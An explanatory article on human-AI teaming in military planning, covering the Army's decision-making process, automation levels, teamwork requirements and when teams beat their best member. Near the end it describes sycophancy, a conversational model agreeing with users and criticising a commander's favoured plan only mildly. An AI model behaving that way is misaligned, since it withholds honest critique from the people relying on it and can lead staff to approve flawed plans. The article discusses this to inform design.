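# Human-AI Teams in Military Decision-Making: How Closely People and Machines Should Work Together

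## What does it mean for people and AI to make a military decision together?

In human-AI teaming for military decisions, a commander's staff works with AI systems to assess a situation, draft and compare plans, and write orders. A human commander still makes the decision. The AI ranges from image-recognition software that finds vehicles in drone footage to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. US Army units and schools have recently tried language models in their planning.

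Public debate about military AI has mostly focused on weapons that select and attack targets on their own, rather than on decisions people and AI make together. Meerveld, Lindelauf and colleagues (2023) object to that focus in *The irresponsibility of not using AI in the military*. They point out that an attack follows many steps of staff work, each of which can be automated to some degree.

### Seven steps to a bridge

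US Army staffs plan with the military decision-making process, a seven-step method for turning an order from a higher headquarters into orders for the units below. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's handbook *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015) describes the steps in detail. The Army has since moved its planning doctrine into a new manual, *Planning and Orders Production* (2022), but the process still has seven steps.

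Suppose a division orders one of its brigades, a few thousand soldiers in several battalions, to seize a bridge within 72 hours so that tanks can follow the brigade across the river.

The process begins with *receipt of mission*. The executive officer, who runs the staff, divides the available time. An Army rule reserves two-thirds of it for subordinate units, so the brigade has 24 of its 72 hours to plan. The staff collects maps and orders and sends the battalions a warning order, which is an early notice of the mission. AI can speed up the reading. *Artificial Staff, Human Command* (Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie, 2026), written by three officers of the 101st Airborne Division for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describes how their brigade used AI tools in a training exercise. One tool extracted the tasks, constraints and deadlines from the division's order, and the brigade got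 a warning order to its battalions within an hour.

In *mission analysis* the staff works out what the order requires. Seizing the bridge is a specified task, and stopping the enemy from blowing it up is an implied one, because the division's order doesn't mention it but the tanks need the bridge to cross. The staff also studies the enemy, terrain, weather and civilians, and lists its assumptions, such as that the bridge can bear a tank. It settles the criteria for judging plans before any plan exists, to remove one source of bias. Much of this is text that an AI can draft. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes how two students at the Army's Command and General Staff College built AI agents that produced task lists, an account of the enemy's likely positions and a mission statement. The agents could describe a map overlay but not draw one, which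 limits their use in planning a river crossing.

*Course of action development* comes third. A course of action, or COA, is a candidate plan. For the bridge the staff might sketch three:

- drive straight across behind smoke and artillery fire;
- land infantry by helicopter on the far bank at night and attack from both ends;
- cross by boat upstream and come at the bridge from the side.

Each COA must pass five tests. It must be feasible with the time and equipment available, acceptable in its likely losses, suitable to the commander's intent, distinguishable from the other plans, and complete. Bombing the defenders off the bridge might be feasible but unsuitable, because it would wreck the bridge. The handbook also warns staffs against the common shortcut of developing one good COA and adding throwaway alternatives.

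An AI could generate dozens of options, but practitioners disagree about whether it should. According to *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, the US government asked in 2024 for proposals to automate this step for battalions. Lajeunesse and colleagues kept AI out of it on principle, because deciding where to mass forces and what risk to run is the commander's job. Their brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, gave the more practical reason that language models handle three-dimensional space poorly, in Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026). Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, criticise a military system called Donovan on similar grounds. A better model could overcome Bell's objection, but not the argument that these decisions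 belong to the commander.

The staff then war-games each plan in a cycle of action, reaction and counteraction, a step called *COA analysis*. The intelligence officer plays the enemy commander and tries to win. For a crossing site, the staff can war-game just that stretch of river in detail.

In a wargame, an AI can play the enemy or judge the results. Weist, Kepley and Musgrove tested one as a judge in Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026). In one turn, a battalion of three companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies. The model put the battalion at 75% of its combat power afterward and the enemy at 40%, which the officers thought too optimistic. When they asked for the reasoning, they found that the model had counted air and artillery support at full effect, while they had assumed, without noticing, that the support would achieve little. They reran the turn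 with marginal support, and the battalion fell to 55%. The exchange exposed the officers' assumption, but it did not establish that 75% was realistic, because the rerun only checked the model's arithmetic against its own reference tables.

Next comes *COA comparison*, often with a decision matrix. The staff scores every plan on every criterion, multiplies by the weight of the criterion and adds up. With invented scores from 1 (worst) to 3 (best), the bridge might look like this:

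| Criterion | Weight | Straight across | Helicopters | Boats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge stays intact | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Few casualties | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Simplicity | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | 8 | 15 | 13 |

The helicopters win when casualties have a weight of 2, but if that weight rises to 5, the boats win by 22 to 21. Software can do these sums instantly and try thousands of weightings, but it cannot find in the data how many lives a bridge is worth, so the commander adjusts the weights. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, warns against relying too heavily on such numbers and recalls the "body count" that Robert McNamara's Pentagon used to measure progress in Vietnam.

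*COA approval* belongs to the commander, who may pick a plan, change one, or reject them all and send the staff back to the third step. The commander also states how much risk to accept. An AI can add little here beyond a clear summary.

Last, the staff writes and distributes the order, which is slow clerical work. Lajeunesse and colleagues rate this among the best uses of AI they found. Their plans officer stood at a map and talked through a defensive operation for about twenty minutes while software transcribed. Half an hour later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the brigade order. Over the planning cycle, the section chiefs also caught AI output with inverted phase lines (the lines on a map that coordinate movement) and with travel times wrong by thirty to sixty minutes, which at the bridge could leave the infantry alone on the far bank.

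### Why staffs want help

Much of this work is done by hand, and Meerveld and colleagues trace two problems to that. One is time, because a modern headquarters receives text, images, sound and sensor readings from many sources, and staff have to combine them while an opponent is trying to decide faster. Staffs are also short of people. The U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026), a paper on large-scale combat, reports that division headquarters struggle to fill their planning cells.

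The other problem is bias, which grows with the volume of data and with time pressure. Anchoring is the habit of judging everything by the first information received. Meerveld and colleagues give the example of helicopter crews who must choose the best battle positions after being given a list of good ones. At the bridge, an early report that the far bank is lightly defended could shape every later estimate. Groupthink is a group's tendency to converge on a view because its members stop challenging one another. Meerveld and colleagues see it mostly when intelligence staffs analyse and assess what they have collected.

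They propose using AI throughout the process. Software can analyse terrain, predict where enemy troops will gather, and help commanders see a war game from the adversary's side. Sensors can detect when a planner's attention is drifting. To counter bias towards a favourite theory, they suggest automated analysis of competing hypotheses, which tests several explanations against the same evidence.

They concede that AI brings its own biases. Any learning system needs built-in assumptions to predict what it has not seen, and it learns from records of past human decisions, including the errors. They do not discuss how a tired staff can anchor on an AI's first draft because it is the first information available, just as it would on a colleague's list. They rely on argument and examples, which show where help would be welcome but not whether people with AI in fact decide better.

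### How much the machine does

Engineers have described the division of work between people and machines for decades, mostly in two ways. The older one comes from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who in 1978 were studying remote-controlled undersea vehicles. They ranked automation by how much of a decision the computer takes over. In the wording that later became standard, the ten levels run roughly as follows:

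1. The computer offers no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if the computer so decides.
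10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

A planning aid that lists every possible crossing site is at level 2. If it recommends the upstream boats, it is at level 4. The important change comes between levels 5 and 6, when the system stops waiting for a person's approval and acts unless someone objects.

A single number, however, can't show that a system gathers nearly all the information but makes none of the choices. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore split a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Each stage has its own level of automation, and together these levels form the system's profile. At the bridge, drones that film the river on a set route automate acquisition. Software that identifies the vehicles in the film and estimates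 the strength of the defence automates analysis. A program that ranks the three COAs automates part of the decision, and one that transmits fire orders to the guns automates action. Defense.info's *Conversational AI as a Cognitive Accelerator* sorts today's military applications in much the same way.

The early stages support what researchers call situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Kerbusch, Keijser and Smit, in *Roles of AI and Simulation for Military Decision Making*, set out these three levels alongside the steps of a military decision. For example, an officer perceives trucks beside a bridge, understands that they belong to engineers laying explosives, and projects that the bridge will be gone by morning. Automation can supply all three, but researchers have spent so long studying the effects of automation levels partly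 because it is unclear whether the officer then understands the situation as well as one who worked it out.

### How much people and machine exchange

Both descriptions measure what the machine does, not the level of collaboration, which is how far people and AI question each other and adjust as they go. A machine can do a great deal with no collaboration at all.

A program might match artillery batteries to targets around the bridge and send each fire mission unless an officer vetoes it within sixty seconds. Such a program is at level 6 and covers everything from analysis to action, but it is barely collaborative. The officer can only veto a mission, and cannot ask the program why it chose one battery over another or tell it that the church by the eastern ramp is full of refugees.

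Lajeunesse and colleagues describe something close to the reverse. The executive officer in their account had an AI tool generate awkward questions about the brigade's plan, such as what would happen to the artillery schedule if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early. The officer then took the questions into the staff meeting. The tool's level of automation was very low, because it proposed no plan and made no choices, yet its output fed directly into the staff's reasoning. The collaboration was still modest, because a person relayed the questions and the researchers mention no further back-and-forth with the tool.

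Kerbusch and colleagues similarly separate the functions an AI performs, such as sensing or generating plans, from its role towards the people it supports. The AI can give advice as an expert system does, work as a "virtual team member" that challenges assumptions, or replace the person performing that function. The same plan generator could fill any of these roles, depending on how its designers and users arrange the work.

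### When it counts as a team

A human-AI team consists of one or more people and one or more AI systems that must coordinate to complete a task. This is close to the definition in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter by a US expert committee. The key condition is interdependence. A soldier relies on a rifle, a helmet and a map, but the committee does not count this equipment as teammates, because it shares no understanding of the task and has no part of it to coordinate. People who report separately to a superior and receive separate orders are not a team either. An AI system qualifies as a teammate if its work and the people's work depend on each other and it can act with some independence.

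The committee argues that teammates need not be equals and that a person should be in charge, both for ethical reasons and because people perform better when they stay engaged. The proposal that an AI should go further and behave as a team player has its own literature and critics.

The term "human-AI team" covers very different arrangements. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 experimental papers and found five distinct kinds of team. They rightly complain that the usual definitions give researchers no clear way to tell a teammate from a tool. They also borrow a more useful distinction from the psychology of human teams, based on how members depend on each other. In *pooled* work, each member contributes without interacting. In *sequential* work, one must finish before another starts, as when the brigade's software waited for the plans officer to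 stop talking. *Reciprocal* work goes back and forth between two members, and in *intensive* work everyone interacts at once. Results from an experiment on sequential work may have little bearing on a staff that argues with its AI, even if both are called human-AI teams.

### Better than what?

Joint performance is how well people and AI do a task together, measured by the outcome. To judge it, an experimenter must score the people alone (*H*), the AI alone (*A*) and the team (*T*) on the same task.

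- **Augmentation** means that the team beats the people alone: *T* > *H*.
- **Synergy**, also called complementary performance, means that the team beats the better of the two working alone: *T* > max(*H*, *A*).

Suppose experienced judges have agreed on the best COA for each of 100 practice crossings. The staff alone finds it 70 times, the AI alone 80 times, and the two together 76 times. The AI has augmented the staff, because together they find six more than the staff alone. There is no synergy, because they find four fewer than the AI alone. If the staff alone had scored 80 and the AI 70, the same 76 would show neither augmentation nor synergy, and the staff would have done better without the AI. Whenever the staff is stronger than the AI, both tests require the team to beat the staff's own score.

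The right comparison depends on the choice being made. A commander deciding whether to give the staff an AI tool needs to know about augmentation, meaning whether the staff perform better with the tool than without it. Synergy helps show whether the people and the AI each contribute something the other lacks. A team without synergy may still be the right arrangement where the AI has no authority to decide alone. The National Academies committee observes that people tend to assume human-AI teams will outperform both people alone and AI alone. It accepts this assumption only if the humans can properly understand, rely on and control the system.

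Military trials seldom produce all three scores. In the mission analysis test at the staff college, fourteen students worked largely by hand and two worked with AI agents. The pair finished in two hours, while the larger group took about five. Weist and Kepley rated the pair's briefing as 60% equivalent to the larger group's. On their scale, 100% meant an exact match with the human product, so even a better mission statement would have counted as a mismatch. The test also had no pair of students working without AI, so its clearest result is the saving in time and labour.

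## What does it take for an AI to be a team player?

Van den Bosch and Bronkhorst, of the Dutch applied research institute TNO, contributed *Human-AI Cooperation to Benefit Military Decision Making* to a 2018 meeting in Bordeaux on big data and AI in military decision-making, held by NATO's science organisation (reported by Air Force Global Strike Command). They wanted AI that works with the people making a decision instead of only giving them an answer. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* (Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues, 2021), also from TNO, cites their paper, among others, for the claim that an AI that collaborates as a human does must sense, understand and react to people's attention, motivation, emotion, creativity, planning and arguments. Korteling and colleagues doubt that a staff needs such a machine.

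A targeting example that Kerbusch and colleagues worked through for the same meeting shows the problem with a bare answer. A staff wants to cut off an enemy's income from oil. Analysts map the wells, refineries, pipelines and roads, and software ranks them by the calculated effect of a strike on each. Kerbusch and colleagues hope the ranking will turn up targets that look counterintuitive but prove highly effective, but a faulty ranking would also turn up counterintuitive targets. If a small pumping station ranks above the main refinery, the software may have found a bottleneck that the analysts missed, or it may have used a two-year-old map of the pipelines. An officer who receives only the list has little except the software's past record to judge which is more likely.

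Kerbusch and colleagues let a human analyst check the ranking and redirect parts of the algorithm. They also sketch a "virtual analyst", which applies their idea of a team member that challenges assumptions to targeting. It would need a model of its user and a way to explain its output.

An AI can do more than hand over a list and still be far from a virtual analyst. It might show which sources its ranking is based on, and let the analyst correct the pipeline map and rerun the ranking. At a higher level of collaboration, it raises objections without being asked. At a still higher level, the AI and the particular people it works with adapt to each other, which researchers call co-learning. Each level requires more from the AI, and usually more of the staff's time.

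### The agreement behind teamwork

Fourteen years before the Bordeaux meeting, researchers had worked out much of what such a partner needs. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a “Team Player” in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (2004), Klein, Woods and colleagues started from how people coordinate and asked what a machine would have to do to join in. They took several ideas from Herbert Clark, a psychologist who studied conversation as a joint activity.

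They argue that teamwork rests on a *basic compact*, a usually tacit agreement to work towards a shared goal, to keep coordination from breaking down, and to tell the others before dropping out. Suppose the artillery officer at the bridge has promised smoke at five in the morning and learns at three that the ammunition trucks are late. Nobody has ordered the officer to warn the infantry, who will be in the open without the smoke, but any competent officer would do it at once. Team members also agree to give way on smaller goals of their own. An intelligence officer who would like another hour with the drone footage stops because the planners need an estimate now.

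A planning tool has no such habit unless someone builds it in. If its feed of river levels fails, it may keep calculating crossing times from yesterday's levels. Klein and colleagues did not expect machines to enter the compact fully. They thought a future agent might, at best, participate as a young child does, taking language literally and missing much of what is going on.

*Common ground* is the knowledge and assumptions that partners share and can count on each other to have. It wears away as a situation changes, often without anyone noticing. Suppose the plan is to attack over a bridge, and everyone on the staff calls it "the crossing." If the commander then moves the main effort upstream, the engineers will use the phrase for the new site, but the gunners may still use it for the old one. The US Army guards against this by having subordinate leaders explain an order back to the commander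 soon after they receive it. Klein and colleagues describe the same practice in general terms, with the receiver of a signal acknowledging it and sending back an interpretation. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (2026), a review of research on human-AI teams, still lists a shared understanding of tasks, goals and expectations among the main conditions for working together.

Partners must also be *mutually predictable*, so that each can plan around what the others will do. The infantry can time its landing because it knows the guns will shift their fire when the first boats touch the bank. An AI tool might rank routes to the river and reorder them whenever a report comes in. Each new ranking may be better than the last, but a transport officer assigning trucks to roads can't plan around a ranking that keeps changing. Klein and colleagues saw that the more a system adapts by itself, the less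 its human partners can foresee what it will do, and this conflict remains.

*Directability* means that people can change what an agent does as circumstances and priorities change. For example, the division may decide overnight that it wants the eastern approach road kept intact for its supply columns. The staff should be able to enter that restriction into the planning tool and have it rework the affected part of the plan without changing what the commander has already approved.

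The other seven challenges concern what passes between partners while they work. An AI should be able to:

- keep track of what its partners are trying to do and whether they are in trouble;
- make its own status and intentions plain;
- pick up the same signals from them;
- take part in negotiating goals when these conflict or change;
- plan together with people, instead of presenting a finished plan;
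- help direct the team's attention, for example by interrupting only when it matters;
- hold down the cost of coordinating.

The last of these conflicts with the rest. When a brigade has 24 hours to plan, every status message it reads and every question it answers takes up some of that time, so an AI that asks for confirmation at every step would be as bad a partner as one that never asks. Officers who have served together for a year can settle many questions with a glance.

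### Designing around dependence

An engineer still has to work out which of these requirements a particular system needs to meet, and for which parts of the job. Matthew Johnson and several of Klein's co-authors developed a method for this called *coactive design*. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues made interdependence central to it in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011). The method starts from how the person and the machine will depend on each other as they work, whereas many earlier approaches focus on which tasks to give the machine or how much autonomy it should have.

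Johnson and colleagues published the full method in 2014. The designer breaks a job into small tasks and asks, for each one, whether the machine can do it reliably, only sometimes, only with help, or not at all. The designer then asks what a person could contribute, and repeats the exercise with the roles reversed. Some dependence turns out to be unavoidable, because one party lacks an ability that the task needs. Other dependence is optional: the machine could manage alone, but would be faster or more reliable with help. For one part of the bridge plan, choosing where helicopters will land the infantry, half of the analysis might look like this:

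| Task | The AI by itself | What an officer can add | What the design must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find flat, open ground | Reliable | Little | A list of sites |
| Judge whether the ground is firm | Unreliable after rain | Reports from patrols | The age of the data, and a way to correct it |
| Weigh a site against the danger to a nearby village | Cannot settle it | The judgement itself | The expected danger for each site, and a way to set limits |
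| Revise the choice when the enemy moves | Fast | Knowledge of which units have already set off | Warning of a change, and a way to freeze parts of the plan |

For the person building the tool, the last column is more useful than a level of automation, even one scored stage by stage.

*How to Cooperate with Intelligent Machines* (Lamballais Tessensohn, van der Vecht and Eikelboom, 2018) draws on both Klein and Johnson to name what such a column usually contains. *Observability* means that partners can see the relevant parts of each other's status and knowledge of the team, the task and the surroundings. The paper keeps *predictability* and *directability* from Klein and colleagues, and specifies that partners can direct each other through anything from explicit commands to hints and suggestions. An AI that draws a planner's attention to an unguarded flank is directing the planner in this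 sense, though it has no authority to give orders.

Most of the practical experience comes from robots. In the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US competition held between 2012 and 2015, teams of engineers guided robots through disaster-response tasks. Johnson and colleagues took part and, as Lamballais Tessensohn and colleagues relay, learned that performance mattered more than autonomy. Sometimes steering the robot by remote control gave the best chance of success. They also found that a system that did 80% of a job with its operators closely involved could be better than one designed to do all of it with hardly any help, and that engineers had to develop the algorithms and the operators' displays together.

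Search and rescue teams have had similar experiences. When operators can't understand or predict what a robot is doing on its own, they go back to steering it by hand, even where its autonomy would have helped. The equivalent in a headquarters would be a staff that quietly returns to its maps and whiteboards. These experiences aren't controlled comparisons, but they give a reason to care about observability and predictability, because people stop using machines that lack them.

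In 2024, Van den Bosch revisited these requirements with Roelofs and added two to observability, predictability and directability. The first is trust calibration, which means that people's trust in a system matches its reliability. The second is that the person and the AI each have a model of the other. An officer should know that the AI tends to get travel times wrong. The AI would be more useful if it took into account that the officer has walked the far bank and needs no description of it, or has been awake for thirty hours. A log of who has seen which report would supply some of this information. Detecting fatigue, doubt or loss of interest requires much more, and an AI that could do so would need something close to the long list of human qualities that Korteling and colleagues question.

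### Teammate or tool?

Researchers disagree partly because some require more of an AI teammate than others. The National Academies committee requires only interdependent work and some independence of action. Lamballais Tessensohn and colleagues set a much higher standard. Their "non-human intelligent collaborator" must understand the goal it shares with people, adapt its own tasks when conditions change, explain the motives for its actions, and combine skill at the task with social skill. Police dogs don't meet this standard, because they don't understand what their handlers are trying to achieve and can't explain what they do. In 2018, Lamballais Tessensohn and colleagues judged that no machine met it either.

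Korteling and colleagues argue that this high bar is out of reach and that clearing it would bring little benefit. They think true collaboration rests on common goals and mutual understanding, and therefore requires human-like general intelligence, which in 2021 they considered a distant prospect. They cite Moravec's paradox as a reason not to pursue it. The paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is that tasks easy for people are often hard for computers, and vice versa. Computers took decades to learn to recognise a friend in a photograph, but they easily multiply two six-digit numbers, which people find hard. Engineers who try to give AI human social abilities are therefore working on the hardest problem to supply something the staff already has. Korteling and colleagues would rather build AI that provides what people lack, such as fast calculation, sound handling of probabilities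 and a memory that does not fade.

They also argue that a machine able to collaborate as a human does would by then be far ahead of people in many other respects, so its partners would struggle to understand how it reached its decisions. Finally, they argue that an AI that reasoned like a person might have the same biases, whereas one that reasons differently can compensate for them. For example, a staff that has anchored on an early report of a lightly defended bank gains little from a partner prone to the same bias.

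Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass, in *Can Robots Be Teammates?* (2007), object on different grounds. They compared robots with good human team members, who, according to research, share goals and ways of understanding the task, put the group's needs before their own, and trust one another. A robot, they argued, has no sense of self and so no interests to put second. They expected people to find robots untrustworthy as teammates and reject them, and they recommended organising the work in other ways. *Human-AI teams* (2023) is much more favourable to the idea, but still treats it as an open question whether people can ever regard or accept AI systems as actual team members.

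Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who has spent his career on user interface design, thinks that the word "teammate" misleads engineers. In *Design Lessons from AI's Two Grand Goals* (2020), he argues that the goal of building useful applications has served people better than the goal of imitating them. A surgical robot, for example, succeeds because a surgeon operates it as a tool rather than treating it as a colleague. Shneiderman also rejects the assumption, built into the ten-level scale, that more automation must mean less human control. A digital camera sets focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer still decides what to shoot and when, and can override the settings. Korteling and colleagues cite Shneiderman in support of designs that combine extensive automation with what they call meaningful human control.

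Much of this criticism does not apply to a modest version of the proposal. Korteling and colleagues concede that specialised AI copes badly with rare and disorderly events, so people have to supervise it and step in. They also want people to keep enough skill to take over. An officer can't take over from a planning tool without knowing what it has done and what it was about to do. Their division of labour therefore requires the tool to be observable and predictable, whether or not it is called a teammate.

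They would base trust mainly on tested performance, and point out that people trust aeroplanes and mobile phones without knowing how they work. But airliners make broadly similar flights many thousands of times a day. Nobody can test a planning aid on the next war in the same way, so the staff also needs signs during use that a task is outside what the tool handles well.

Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, view AI as a prospective teammate without implying that it has human-like agency. They use the term to draw attention to the process of working together and the need for clear lines of authority. In their scheme, an AI's role can vary in flexibility, from fixed to adaptive behaviour, and separately in agency, from responding when asked to acting by itself. For safety-critical or value-laden decisions, they recommend an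 adviser with little agency that organises information and points out inconsistencies, because people cannot delegate accountability to it. RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made* adds that designers can shape the interaction to give more weight to the person or to the machine.

An AI at this modest level would show which data it used, accept corrections, and point out when a plan contradicts the commander's stated intent. It would not need human-like general intelligence, because it would not have to read anyone's mood or have goals of its own. Shneiderman could build the same system and call it a powerful tool, so up to this level the disagreement is mostly about the name.

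Two objections still hold. One is Groom and Nass's point that a program has no commitment to anybody, and the basic compact is a commitment. The people around the AI have to make that commitment, or the staff will be relying on one that nobody has made. Engineers have to design the tool to announce when its river data has stopped, and an officer has to be responsible for checking.

The other concerns human-like manners, which designers can add whether or not the AI really collaborates. Lamballais Tessensohn and colleagues report that some bomb-disposal teams grew so attached to their robots that they hesitated to send them into danger, which was the robots' purpose. They also describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people who believe that intelligence is fixed were more reluctant to ask for help from a human-like AI than from a plainer one, apparently for fear of losing face.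 That could matter in a hierarchy, where officers worry about looking foolish. Hanna and Richards, however, found that virtual agents with more agreeable personalities led to a stronger shared understanding of the task. The setting was simple, and Lamballais Tessensohn and colleagues consider it only plausible that personality also matters in more complex collaboration.

### What conversation changes

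Korteling and colleagues wrote that AI had difficulty interpreting human language and symbols, and would continue to in the near future. That premise no longer holds, as the 101st Airborne's dictated brigade order shows. They also expected the gains to come from linking many specialised systems, though they mentioned GPT-3, an early large language model, as a sign that one system could learn several tasks. A staff can now use one general model to summarise an order, play the enemy and look for contradictions in a plan.

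Their claim that AI would have a very different profile of abilities from people has held up much better. A model that drafts a clear mission statement may still misjudge a hillside or a travel time. Officers can't infer from its good prose that it is competent at the rest of the job, as they might with a young captain. Korteling and colleagues wanted to train people to understand this difference, under the name "intelligence awareness", and fluent models have made the training more necessary.

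An AI that can use ordinary language can meet several of the 2004 requirements far more easily. An officer can tell the artillery program that refugees are sheltering in the church, whereas an older system would have needed a form with a field for that information. The model can restate an order in its own words, giving the officer a chance to catch a misreading. Gonzalez and colleagues describe models that detect conflicts between goals, ask people to clarify their priorities, suggest alternatives, or argue as a devil's advocate. They cite work in which an AI's clarifying questions helped people in democratic debates find common ground on contentious issues. This kind of help resembles what Kerbusch and colleagues imagined for their virtual analyst in 2018, although the people in those debates were not planning a military operation under time pressure.

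Common ground is harder to judge. When a colleague answers "understood" to an instruction, that is some evidence of understanding, because a confused colleague would normally ask. A language model can give the same answer and then fail to follow the instruction ten pages later. It also works only from its training and the information that people and their systems give it. If the commander rules out the boats in a hallway conversation and nobody enters that decision, the model's plans will still include them.

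Predictability has in some ways worsened. A model may answer the same question differently at different times or after a small change in wording, and a new version can behave differently from the one the staff trained with. Observability is also a problem, because explanations produced after the fact can be incomplete or misleading, as Gonzalez and colleagues warn. Korteling and colleagues had asked whether a real black box might deserve more trust than the human brain, a black box that confabulates, or makes up its reasons. The question now also applies to a machine that will supply reasons for anything on request.

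They also assumed that machines serve people with no self-interest or hidden agenda. Even if that is true, a conversational model can serve people badly by agreeing with them, which researchers call sycophancy. According to *Stories of Purpose*, a website from The Hague, "Digital yes-men" by Jonathan Kwik of the city's Asser Institute examines sycophancy in military assistants. Kwik regards it as a serious danger on the battlefield and proposes better design and training. It would do a staff most harm when the model is criticising plans, the role that advocates of teaming value most. If the model has been told that the commander favours the helicopters, it may criticise the helicopter plan only mildly, and the staff may take that as a sign that the plan is sound. Hanna and Richards's agreeable agents strengthened a shared understanding of the task, but people and an AI can also share a mistaken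 understanding. One easy precaution is to ask the model for the case against each plan before telling it which one the commander prefers.

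## When does a team do better than its best member?

Staff using an AI that can show its sources, accept corrections and argue against a plan may still do worse than the AI would have done alone, depending on which of its answers they change. In most experiments, a machine proposes an answer and a person makes the final decision. For this simple arrangement, a few lines of algebra give the condition under which the team does better than its best member.

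### Repaired errors and spoiled answers

Assume that every question has one right answer and that all mistakes cost the same. Three numbers then fix the team's score:

- *p*, the machine's accuracy when it works alone;
- *r*, the share of its correct answers that the person spoils, by deciding on a wrong answer instead;
- *o*, the share of its errors that the person puts right.

The team reaches the right answer if the machine was right and the person left its answer standing, which happens in *p*(1 − *r*) of all cases. It also does so if the machine was wrong and the person repaired the error, which happens in (1 − *p*)*o* of them. Team accuracy is therefore:

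*T* = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*o*

The machine alone scores *p*, so the team beats it only if

(1 − *p*)*o* > *pr*

To do better than the AI alone, reviewers have to correct more of its wrong answers than they make wrong among its right ones. The staff in the earlier example found the best plan for 76 of 100 practice crossings when working with an AI that found it for 80 alone. They could have scored 76 by correcting 6 of the AI's 20 errors and changing 10 of its 80 correct answers to wrong ones.

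Suppose reviewers correct 30% of a machine's errors, however accurate it is. The last column shows how many of its correct answers they can change to wrong ones before they cancel out those corrections.

| Machine's accuracy | Errors per 100 answers | Errors repaired | Correct answers they may spoil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 12 | 12 of 60, or 1 in 5 |
| 80% | 20 | 6 | 6 of 80, or about 1 in 13 |
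| 90% | 10 | 3 | 3 of 90, or 1 in 30 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 of 99, or 1 in 330 |

The allowance shrinks because a better machine leaves fewer errors for a reviewer to repair and more correct answers to spoil. The inequality is equivalent to *o*/*r* > *p*/(1 − *p*). If the machine is right 60% of the time, reviewers must be more than one and a half times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. At 90%, they must be more than nine times as likely.

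Overruling the machine more often does not help by itself. Suppose a reviewer overrules it on one yes-or-no question in ten but cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Then *r* and *o* are both 10%, and the team scores lower than the machine would alone if the machine is right more than half the time.

When the people are better than the machine, the team has to beat the people's score, so the machine's advice has to correct more mistakes than it causes.

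Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a version of this result that uses only the cases where the person and the machine disagree. They assume that the team always keeps an answer on which the two agree. Synergy then occurs if and only if the person is right more often than not when the final decision sides with the person against the machine, and the machine is right more often than not when the decision sides with the machine. If the machine is more accurate overall, the second condition follows from the first.

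They applied this to seven medical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis and then made a final decision. They found synergy in three. The values of *r* and *o* below follow from the counts they published for two of the studies.

| | Knee scans | Colorectal lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 76% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 73% |
| Together | 77% | 80% |
| AI errors repaired (*o*) | 66% | 42% |
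| Correct AI answers spoiled (*r*) | 20% | 5% |

The radiologists who read the knee scans corrected two-thirds of the AI's errors but were still less accurate than the AI alone. They were a little over three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to change a right answer to a wrong one. To match an AI that accurate, they needed to be four times as likely. The endoscopists corrected a smaller share of the AI's errors but rarely changed its right answers to wrong ones.

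The failures seem to come more from clinicians rejecting correct advice than from the "dominance trap" that Campagner and colleagues describe, in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. In their data, the radiologists gave up a correct diagnosis when the AI was wrong in only 21 of 223 cases, but kept a wrong diagnosis when the AI was right in 238 of 284. In all four studies without synergy, clinicians who started out wrong rejected the AI's correct answer more often than they accepted it. The AI in these studies was simulated, so the clinicians may have had little reason to trust it, and committing to a diagnosis beforehand may have made them stubborn.

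### Errors that people and machines do not share

How many of the machine's errors reviewers can correct depends partly on whether they fail on the same questions. Suppose again that the AI finds the best plan for 80 crossings in 100 and the staff, working alone, for 70. If their errors are unrelated, the staff will be right on about 14 of the 20 crossings that the AI gets wrong, and someone who always knew which of the two to believe would choose the best plan for about 94. If the staff's 30 errors include all 20 of those crossings, the same person would choose the best plan for only 80.

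Mark Steyvers and colleagues built a Bayesian model that combines human and machine predictions, and Patrick Hemmer and colleagues have analysed where complementary performance comes from. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) conclude from this work that people and machine must make different errors and that the team needs a way to exploit the difference. According to Campagner and colleagues, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg proved that a rule for combining answers cannot in general make a team outperform its best member if it considers only each partner's overall accuracy. A staff therefore needs clues about the particular case, such as the age of the map used to plan a route.

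Overlap in the partners' information also matters. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models an ideal decision-maker who knows how much of the machine's information they already have. Seeing the machine's answer never makes this person do worse, but it helps less as the overlap grows. Real people can easily count the same evidence twice. If an intelligence officer and an AI both estimate the enemy's strength at the bridge from the same drone footage, their agreement is weak confirmation, though it may feel independent.

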